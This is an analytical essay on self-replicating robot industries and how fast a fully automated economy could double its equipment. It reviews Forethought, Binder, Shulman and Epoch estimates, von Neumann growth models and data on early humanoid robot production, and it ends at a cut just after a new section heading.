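# Self-Replicating Robot Factories and the Speed of a Private Industrial Buildup

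## What a self-replicating industrial loop is

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines, factories and mines that can together make more of everything in the set. Robots dig the ore, run the smelters, machine the parts, assemble more robots and build new factories, mines and power plants, which the new robots then staff. Each round adds equipment, so the next round is larger. No single machine has to copy itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, describes many machines spread across many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. It treats a lone robot that builds a copy of itself as unlikely.

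Today's industry already comes close to replicating itself, but it cannot make its own workers. Steelworks contain a great deal of steel, and machine-tool makers use many machine tools in their own shops.

### Why labour sets the pace

A firm that doubles its machines without adding staff gets much less than twice the output, because the extra machines stand idle. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) attributes the slow growth of modern economies to this constraint. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because additional factories would have nobody to run them. Machines have taken over one task after another, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that human labour has always complemented them and eventually limited output, and that the capital stock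 has grown roughly in line with the economy since the Industrial Revolution.

If AI can do the work, a worker becomes a product, a robot body plus the chips that run it, and the economy can build more workers just as it builds lathes. Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that the mechanical technology is ready. Industrial arms have exceeded human force and precision for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work under competent control, which was the expensive part. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour paid $30 an hour covers its price in six weeks.

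All of this depends on the supposition. Binder writes that current systems are not close to AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, though they said it was improving fast. Economists who expect little growth from AI mostly doubt the premise too. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and he objects that it is essentially based on AI never improving past its 2023 abilities. The objection seems fair, but the dispute then becomes whether AI will learn to do nearly all physical work, which a table of what industries buy from each other can't settle.

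### Doubling time, seed and closure

Doubling time is how long a stock of productive equipment takes to double. For steady growth, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly growth rate. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, and an industry growing at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year doubles in about one year.

The seed is the starting set of equipment. If the seed has size K₀ and the doubling time is T, the stock after t years is K₀ × 2^(t/T). The time to reach a target size is T × log₂(target/K₀), so halving the seed adds only one doubling time, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about ten.

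Outsiders can also keep feeding a seed while it grows. The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical essays, models an autonomous sector that takes goods from the ordinary economy and reinvests all of its own output. Write K for the sector's equipment, g for its own growth rate, Y for national output and s for the share of Y that investors divert to it each year. Then

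dK/dt = gK + sY,

and if Y stays constant and K starts from zero, K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Doubling s doubles K at every date, which puts the sector one doubling time ahead of where it would have been. In the long run it grows at rate g whatever the investors put in.

Closure is the share of an industry's parts, materials and energy that it makes itself. The rest is imported, and the replication literature calls the imported parts "vitamins". An industry with 95% closure by value must buy the other 5% of every new unit of equipment, so its purchases double each time the industry doubles. After ten doublings, it needs about a thousand times as many imported parts a year as it did at the start. Measuring closure by value can also mislead, because a controller chip may account for only 1% of a robot's cost, but the robot can't be built without it.

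### From automata to a factory on the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first rigorous model of machine self-reproduction in the 1940s. He designed a pattern in a grid of simple cells that reads a coded description of itself, builds what the description specifies and then copies the description into the offspring. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. It showed that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but the model leaves out the materials and energy that a physical factory needs. Von Neumann also worked out how to compute the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, which economists now call the von Neumann growth rate.

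NASA studied the engineering in a 1980 summer study at the University of Santa Clara. According to the abstract of *Advanced automation for space missions*, the participants examined four possible missions, including a self-replicating, growing factory on the Moon, and assessed which AI and machine technologies such missions would need to be feasible by the end of the century. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes the factory as an automated, reprogrammable, remotely controlled plant that could build copies of itself, which could then build more. Freitas (1981), reporting on the same study, proposed growing the factory from a 100-ton seed and then discussed materials closure. *Self-replicating systems*, by Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, works through the mathematics of several kinds of exponential growth and outlines a 20-year programme of development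 and demonstration.

The idea had critics from the beginning, and no lunar factory had been built by the end of the century. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a remark from the period that the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, considered the loop on Earth. A seed there can draw on several billion workers, the car industry and every existing supplier, whereas a lunar seed has to arrive by rocket and do almost everything for itself.

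On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he argued that human workers directed by AI would build the first large wave of robots. Even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part doing manual work. Once AI can do the looking and deciding, an untrained person wearing a headset and a smartphone can follow its step-by-step instructions. If hand motions make up something like a tenth of present work, a rich country could expand its manual labour about tenfold by moving people out of offices and supervision.

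The next step is converting existing factories, such as car plants, to make robots. Robot makers produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while carmakers produce more than 60 million cars on revenue of over two trillion dollars. Shulman estimates that the car industry's output, measured by mass, would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year, though high-end robots cost somewhat more per kilogram than cars. He cites as a precedent the American conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War, which took several years.

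Shulman then asks how long the whole set of computers, robots and factories would take to produce its own equivalent. A robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself in months, but he warns that this is only a financial return. Companies spread the cost of a factory over ten years or so of production. An industry doubling in one year has to build the whole factory for that year's output, so its capital costs rise about tenfold. He expects larger scale, better design and the disappearance of most wages to cut costs by about as much, and he estimates a doubling time of under a year at first and months later.

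The tenfold rise in capital cost follows from the accounting, but the tenfold saving is a judgement about how far costs could fall, and the short doubling time depends on that saving. Shulman discussed the same problem for computer chips in June 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. A $30,000 AI chip doing work worth $100 an hour earns back its price in 300 hours. But TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment and yearly revenue of about $70 billion, so chips would cost far more if a single year's sales had to pay for all of it. Shulman thinks the value of a chip's work exceeds its price by enough to cover the increase.

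Shulman also points to biology. Cyanobacteria living on sunlight can double in as little as 12 hours, duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies, which have small brains and bodies that move, can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. These examples show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they give little idea of how soon an industry of steel and silicon could do it. Shulman concedes that the fastest organisms need ideal conditions, which someone has to set up.

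Forethought's 2025 note divides much the same material into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and then nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. AI-directed labour will probably come first because it needs only better AI, not new robots. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods. Binder's series, which grew out of a project that Holden Karnofsky started, uses government records of what each industry buys from the others instead of Shulman's payback calculations. Its first part estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, and later parts cover better production methods and cheaper power.

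### A national loop and a private one

Most of this literature concerns countries. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, for example, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the entire world. The claim that a whole economy could grow this way often appears alongside a second claim, that a small group could start the loop privately and grow it to rival a state. The second claim bears on whether a few people could use AI to seize power. Military strength depends on industry, and building either has so far required the cooperation of many workers and soldiers. A group that could grow an industry without them would not face that constraint.

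The evidence for the first claim applies only partly to a private loop. Binder's tables describe the United States, where nearly every part already has a supplier. A private loop can use the same machines, but it has to buy whatever it cannot make, from firms that can refuse to sell and under laws that can change. Binder also argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers, because everyone the machines displace can move to the remaining task. A nation already has those workers, but a private group would have to hire them.

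In the second part of the series, Binder writes that a group of investors could "in principle" divert some of the economy's output into an operation whose robots build more robots and factories. But he models this operation as receiving a fixed share of GDP every year, so even a small group of investors would need to control a noticeable share of a nation's output.

One kind of small group is a few people with enough money for a workshop or a small factory. Their main limitation is scale. If they start with a millionth of a state's equipment, they need about twenty doublings to match it. That would take twenty years at one doubling a year, even if the state added no equipment in the meantime. They also depend on suppliers for nearly everything difficult to make, and they need the same permits as any other business. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names heads of state, military officials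 and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely to attempt a seizure of power, and the people in this group are none of these.

The leaders of a very rich firm can reach scale much more easily. They can buy factories, sign long supply contracts and perhaps keep the best AI for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an illustrative scenario in which a company automates its own staff, takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots on a vast scale. When the government eventually moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build swarms of tiny drones. But states govern the land such a firm builds on and have authority over its suppliers, so it depends on their permission and could be stopped before it grows that large. The scenario depends on the government acting only after the industrial base is enormous. If the government acted two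 or three doublings earlier, it would face a firm a quarter or an eighth of the size.

A faction inside a government, such as a head of state with a few loyal officials, can grant itself many of the permits and use the state's existing contracts. Forethought suggests that such a faction might abuse procurement to build a personal guard. It has little time, because elections, courts, legislatures and rival officials can interrupt it. It also doesn't own the factories it orders from, and it has less reason than a company to grow a new industry. A state already has an army, and most of the military routes to a coup that Forethought describes involve taking control of that army once AI systems run much of it.

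## How fast an automated economy could double

Forethought and Binder both estimate a doubling time of roughly a year. Forethought compares the value of what factories and robots produce with what they cost, while Binder uses US government records of what each industry buys from the others. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Binder helped suggest Forethought's first method and both take the value of American equipment from the same government agency. Both also assume that AI can already do nearly all physical and mental work, and neither estimates when the doubling could begin.

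### Equipment divided by output

The simplest estimate of doubling time is how long a stock of equipment takes to produce its own value. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year (its sales minus the materials and services it buys) could pay for a copy of itself in a year, and one that adds half as much would need two. Forethought estimates about two years for American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. Its page gives both sums in billions rather than trillions, which must be a slip, and its summary table inverts the division, but neither error changes the answer.

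Forethought then adjusts the doubling time. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, and robots would cost something too, but running factories day and night should more than make up for that. Large factories often take over a year to build, which Forethought counts as a small delay. It also supposes that very capable AI controlling every machine could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and it settles on an estimate of a year or less.

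The two-year figure overstates the doubling time in one way, because it assumes that new machines do no work until the existing equipment has made its own equivalent. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only manufacturing. Factories buy electricity, ore and construction work from other industries, whose equipment would also have to double.

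### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Forethought's second estimate assumes that humanoid robots as capable as human workers arrive tomorrow at today's prices. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

This figure runs into the problem that Shulman raised, that factory costs now spread over ten years or so would fall within a single doubling. If the industry doubles every T years, the factory part of each robot's cost rises by a factor of 10/T. Suppose factories and their machinery account for a fraction f of the robot's price. The doubling time is then the T at which a robot's work just covers its cost, in thousands of dollars:

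240·T = 100·(1 − f) + 100·f·(10/T)

T is 1.1 years if factory cost is a fifth of the price (f = 0.2), 1.6 years if it is half, and 2.0 years if it is the whole price. The five months therefore becomes one to two years, which is the range Forethought gives. Forethought checks only the two-year case, saying that robots would produce six times as much as in five months while factory costs rise fivefold. But 24 months is only 4.8 times five months, so if factories account for the whole cost, output over two years would only roughly match it.

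Building quickly also costs more. A new factory now takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building one within weeks. Forethought thinks the extra cost becomes small at a doubling time of about two years.

Forethought then lowers the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers, managers and office staff who may account for half the cost of a robot. Halving every cost in the formula gives a range of 0.7 to 1.4 years. The doubling time falls by less than half because faster doubling makes the factories more expensive again. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the first, and its conclusions aren't entirely consistent. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends by suggesting a few years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar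 panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

### Von Neumann's calculation

Both of these estimates represent the supply chain by a price, whereas von Neumann's model tracks the goods themselves. QuantEcon's teaching text *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes an economy as a list of activities, each of which uses up some goods and produces others one period later. The economy cannot use more of a good in one period than it made in the period before. The problem is to find the largest factor α by which every activity can grow each period within that limit. In matrix form, this means choosing the activity levels x to get the largest α for which xᵀB ≥ αxᵀA, where A holds the inputs and B the outputs.

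A largest α exists if every activity uses up at least one good and every good the economy uses is made by some activity. The second condition amounts to full closure. A loop that must import parts does not satisfy it, and its growth also depends on how fast outsiders will sell them.

An invented economy with two industries, machines and materials, shows how the calculation works:

- To make one machine a year, the machine industry needs 0.5 machines in place and uses up 0.4 tonnes of materials.
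- To make one tonne of materials a year, the materials industry needs 1.5 machines in place and uses up 0.2 tonnes of its own product.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes M machines and R tonnes of materials a year. Making the machines uses 0.4M tonnes of materials and making the materials uses 0.2R, so R = 0.4M + 0.2R, which gives R = 0.5M. The machine industry needs 0.5M machines in place and the materials industry needs 1.5 × 0.5M, for a total of 1.25M. The year's M new machines must replace the tenth of these that wear out and also supply growth at rate g, so M = (0.1 + g) × 1.25M. That gives g = 0.7 a year, so the economy doubles in about a year.

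The materials industry holds 60% of the machines and largely determines how fast the economy doubles. In the machine industry, half a machine makes a whole one every year, so a calculation based on that industry alone would give too short a doubling time, under five months. If every machine ran twice as many hours, the economy would need half as many machines for the same output, and g would rise to 1.5, but each new machine would still use up 0.4 tonnes of materials.

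Binder solves the same problem with 398 industries, to which he adds one that makes robots and one that sells computing. Write x for the yearly output of every industry, U for the goods each uses up, C for the equipment each must have in place and W for the part of it that wears out each year. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

has a solution with every industry's output above zero. The solution also gives the best mix of industries. Binder takes the figures from the 2017 tables, the latest available in this detail. Binder's magazine article mentions 402 industries, but the calculation keeps only the categories that the tables list both as a product and as the industry that makes it.

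Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. That forecast looked five years ahead in an economy that still employed people, so it is better evidence for input-output accounting than for extrapolating to full automation.

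### Binder's growth rates

How fast an automated economy could double depends mostly on how many hours its equipment runs. The table gives the rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion* once robots and computing replace all workers, then the rates after Binder adjusts them for costlier mining and fuel and for construction delays.

| How the equipment runs | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth with mining costs and delays | Doubling time |
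|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| Round the clock, with normal stops | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Every hour of the year, without stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.95 | 0.7 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces still need to cool and cutting tools still wear out. He assumes a machine wears out at the same rate however many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the round-the-clock rate would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results.

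Replacing labour costs little in this model. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and uses the estimate in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces more than a hundred workers. Robot making and data centres together take up about 2% of output. When Binder makes the robots ten times as expensive and the computing requirement ten times as large, the round-the-clock growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which gives a doubling time of 1.5 years.

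The uncertainty about computing is much larger than tenfold, however. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and at a hundred times the central figure, the $425,000 server would replace little more than one worker. Growth would then depend heavily on how fast the economy could make chips. Binder expects computing costs for any given level of ability to keep falling quickly. He also doubts that chip production would hold the economy back, but he says he hasn't investigated it in detail, and the tables combine the simplest and most advanced chips in a single row for semiconductors.

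The table also assumes that the economy reinvests everything. To estimate how much people would choose to reinvest, Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard economic model in which growth is (g − ρ)/η. Here g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. If people discount the future only slightly, they reinvest almost everything when η is 1 and about half when η is 2. With middling values of ρ and η, growth falls from the von Neumann rate of 0.59 to 0.32, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years.

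Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries start level, each able to grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years. This argument applies to rivals who already fear each other. A private owner with no population to feed could also reinvest nearly everything, but would have to sell some of the output to pay for whatever it could not make itself.

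### What construction delays do

A machine that takes a year to install contributes nothing during that year, and at these growth rates a year is worth a doubling. Suppose an industry produces new equipment each year equal to a fraction a of the equipment it has at work, and each new piece starts work only after a delay of t years. If the industry grows steadily at rate g, the equipment arriving today came from a stock that was smaller by a factor of exp(−g·t). So

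g = a·exp(−g·t)

The unknown g appears on both sides, because faster growth makes the same delay more costly. A computer, or a few rounds of guessing, solves it quickly. The doubling times for two reinvestment rates are:

| | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.87 years | 1.17 years | 1.84 years |
| a = 1.6 | 0.43 years | 0.71 years | 1.28 years |

Doubling the productivity of machines (a) halves the doubling time when there is no construction delay, but shortens it by less than a third when the delay is two years. An industry that already reproduces quickly therefore gains more from faster construction than from better machines.

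The delay in the formula is an average over all the equipment. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average piece of a factory waits about half the construction time before it is used. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working round the clock could finish in three to six months. The figures in his summary are more cautious, assuming an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which implies about a year of construction. If the average wait for buildings were two years and equipment arrived at once, his round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. The drop is smaller than the one-industry formula suggests because buildings and other structures make up only about half of the capital.

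### Changing how things are made

All of these rates assume that every industry keeps producing as it did in 2017. In his third part, Binder drops that assumption and considers how much faster the economy could grow with methods that already exist or once did. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

An automated firm doesn't need offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs or factory washrooms, and Binder is most confident about this saving. Combined with putting up buildings at the fastest demonstrated speeds, it raises the rate to 0.88. Every plant could also copy the practices of the best ones. Today the plant at the 90th percentile of an industry gets roughly 50% more out of its inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.

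He also expects equipment to be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of the machine's life the economy would be about a billion times larger and the machine would be a negligible part of it. Finally, robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, so firms would return to methods that use more labour and less equipment. With all four changes, the rate reaches about 1.3.

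A separate calculation uses American tables going back to 1947. If labour were free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as today's, because later factories replaced workers with machinery and so need more equipment per unit of output. Binder uses a computer to choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 products that he considers comparable across the years. Combining these choices with three of the changes above gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8.

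These figures are much less secure than the one-year doubling. Binder says that his limits on how much cheaper designers could make each kind of equipment are estimates by Claude, an AI model, with no measurements behind them. His estimates of how readily firms swap machines for labour come from small changes in wages, and he applies them to a wage fall of more than 90%. The delays include no time for regulation, on the assumption that AI removes it all. Steelworks of the 1947 kind are no longer sold, so someone would have to redesign the old plants and set up production of their parts. Some gain is plausible, since firms chose today's methods to save labour that would no longer be scarce, but its size is a rough guess.

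Forethought also expects growth to speed up with experience. In many industries, costs halve with every few doublings of production, about three for the economy as a whole. If robots follow that pattern and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. These times add up to six years, by which point the stock would be infinite. Some limit must therefore break the pattern, and Forethought notes that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold them back.

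### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate is the growth rate of an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17.1% in the fastest-growing economy, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. An economy can't reinvest haircuts or insurance policies, so it has to build up the industries that make equipment before it can grow at full speed.

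Binder's second part models this change with a simplified table of 71 industries. A planner decides each industry's output and investment, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. He tracks energy because everything else needs it and it grows most slowly. Power generation is already a large part of the economy, and new plants need a lot of equipment. With equipment running round the clock and no construction delays, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years. Realistic delays raise this to about four years. In a version where the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment comes into use after an average delay of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster.

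Dismantling existing assets for reuse would speed the buildup very little. The country has about $50 trillion in assets, but much of that is housing, shops and hospitals that people still use, and a house contains few parts that a factory needs. Reusing even an unrealistically large share of the dismantled material would save a few months at most. Robots are not the constraint in this model; their number passes 20 million around the fourth year.

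Four years may be too short, because the model starts with a mature automated economy and a planner who makes no mistakes. Real investors would need time to see the opportunity, and robot builders would need time to learn. Four years may also be too long, because companies would probably have built many robot factories and power plants before AI could do everything. Binder notes both possibilities but doesn't estimate which matters more.

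### The dispute over explosive growth

Most economists expect much slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, which would double an economy in about 28 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, experts expected annual growth of only about 4%.

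That last figure complicates Binder's view that economists reach low numbers because they reject his premise. The study attributes most of the experts' disagreement to different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Still, AI surpasses people at many tasks in the study's scenario but does all of them in Binder's, and that difference could explain much of the gap.

The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices used to calculate GDP. If machines and metals became almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever stayed scarce, such as personal care, and GDP could grow slowly while the tonnage produced doubled every year. Economists call the rising relative cost of such services cost disease. Binder accepts that it would happen but says physical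 production would still expand. Physical output is the better measure for comparing industrial or military strength.

Economic theory also allows fast growth. Once machines can do the work of people, output rises in proportion to equipment, and growth can continue without new ideas. Economists call this an AK model. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list the rapid growth of an AI workforce among the main reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as now, and weigh these reasons against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

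The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts depend on the AK model, in which output grows in proportion to capital, though the paper expects AI to greatly speed up scientific and technological progress. Binder's calculation also assumes that doubling every industry doubles output, but he takes the industries' proportions from actual production data. The common objection that new ideas are getting harder to find does little to undermine his calculation, because he assumes no new technology.

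Delay is a stronger objection. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the buildup by a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AI that can do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects regulation to slow the robots without stopping them, because a state that banned them would lose the factories to neighboring states. This is a reasonable prediction about the world as a whole over decades, but it is much less informative about any particular builder, who could lose several doublings while waiting for one government. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

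The main question is whether automation would be complete. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), a very preliminary paper, argues that "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. When production needs many tasks done together, the tasks that improve most slowly limit the whole, however good machines become at the rest. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, displaced workers could move into those tasks and output could still grow twentyfold. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at his rates, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

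The answer works for tasks that almost anyone can learn, but less well if the remaining task takes years of training, as repairing a chip-making machine might, because retrained office workers would not speed up the repairs. The twentyfold figure also assumes that people do the remaining tasks as productively as they do now, and that robots can do the other nineteen.

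## The first robots and the human labour they still need

Binder's growth rates are for an economy that already has robots. People in ordinary factories would have to make the first generation, and their output over a few years determines how many robots the self-replicating loop starts with. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that output for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They suppose that robots suddenly learn to do most manual work, that demand is almost unlimited, and that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first few waves.

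### How many robots ordinary factories could make

The last column of the table assumes a massive jump in demand at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million the central estimate |
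| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no range given |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | no separate range given |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Humanoid production is doubling fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. The number produced is also uncertain. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts Chinese shipments alone at about 18,000 in 2025, which is more than Epoch's figure for the whole world, with 62,500 expected in 2026. Industrial robots, by contrast, are a mature product. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million of them at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

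To estimate how much faster output could rise, Denain and Rivière compared the yearly growth of several products before and after a sudden jump in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it, an acceleration of 2.2 times. Soviet tank production accelerated 1.4 times. Applying that range to mature robot products, such as arms and drones, gives a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. The range excludes the two extremes in their data. World production of small drones steered through a camera accelerated only 1.2 times with the war in Ukraine, though makers who started in workshops later built over two million a year. American synthetic rubber production accelerated more than fourfold, but the industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

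The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about thirty times the number made in 2025. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, because suppliers make two million a year and each robot needs four. There are enough torque sensors and precise position encoders for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. The supply of cameras, bearings and batteries is far from limiting production.

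These ceilings assume that no other industry buys any of the parts, so the real limits are lower. They also assume simple hands, but Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. If other makers copied that, each robot could need three times as many reducers. However, reducer makers need no clean rooms and can expand. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a jump in demand, and think a ten- to thirtyfold rise is plausible if demand does jump. Because new factories also take time to open, they count only about two years of full-speed humanoid production before the end of 2030. Their range is therefore lower than the 10 to 30 million a year that the historical cases alone would suggest.

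Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab plant, which has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. These numbers cover assembly only, and the people who make the motors, reducers and sensors work for other firms.

### What robots can do in factories

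Epoch's scenario starts with robots that can do most manual work, but the humanoids in factories in late 2026 mostly do one task at one station. In the longest-running American trial, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 humanoid spent about ten months of 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW reports that it placed more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that carmakers publish almost no figures for how fast people do the same work, and that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes.

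In a Chinese trial, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids made by Leju Robotics load parts at the wheel-bearing maker ZhaoFeng. In a year they handled over 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker about 15, so one skilled worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in about 250 hours, or roughly six weeks. Robots do better at some jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. The same robot model completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics plant, according to its maker, PIABOT Robotics.

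A 98% success rate is good for one station, but failures add up over a whole process. If a product needs 20 steps in a row and each succeeds 98% of the time, only about two-thirds of products get through without a failure. Robots can retry some failed steps, but people have to deal with the rest.

Gripping is harder for robots than walking. ZhaoFeng's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the bearing parts steadily. The sewing-technology company Aitu says its robots succeed in separating two pieces of fabric 97% of the time, but only for one type of product and one type of fabric. Too much force distorts the cloth and too little lets it slip. Binder thinks people overestimate this problem. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so crude hands can do a lot if the control is good enough. Engineers could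 also mount tools directly on a robot arm.

Figure's latest test suggests that control is improving quickly. In September 2026 the company reported that its robots completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes they had never been in, compared with 9% for a model trained without its recordings of human behaviour. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the recordings account for the difference. A robot that fails 44% of the time is a long way from running a factory, and training data is scarce. City News Service reports that a general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of recordings from real machines, and that only about 500,000 hours exist. A new training centre in Cixi, in eastern China, expects to produce about 90 hours a day with 40 robots. At that rate it would take about 300 years to record ten million hours, so the data will have to come from hundreds of centres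 or from robots already at work.

Companies publish little about how long robots run between repairs. City News Service says the Kuavo robots' mean time between failures meets the required standard, but it gives no number. Figure's newer robot, Figure 03, walked on a treadmill for nine days while powered by a cable, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*. During about 200 hours of parcel sorting in May 2026, Figure's robots worked in turns, leaving to recharge after three or four hours. Figure retired the Figure 02 model on 30 September 2026, less than a year after the BMW trial, and sent most of the remaining robots to a foundry for recycling. First-generation robots may have short working lives, if only because better ones replace them.

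### When AI could do without people

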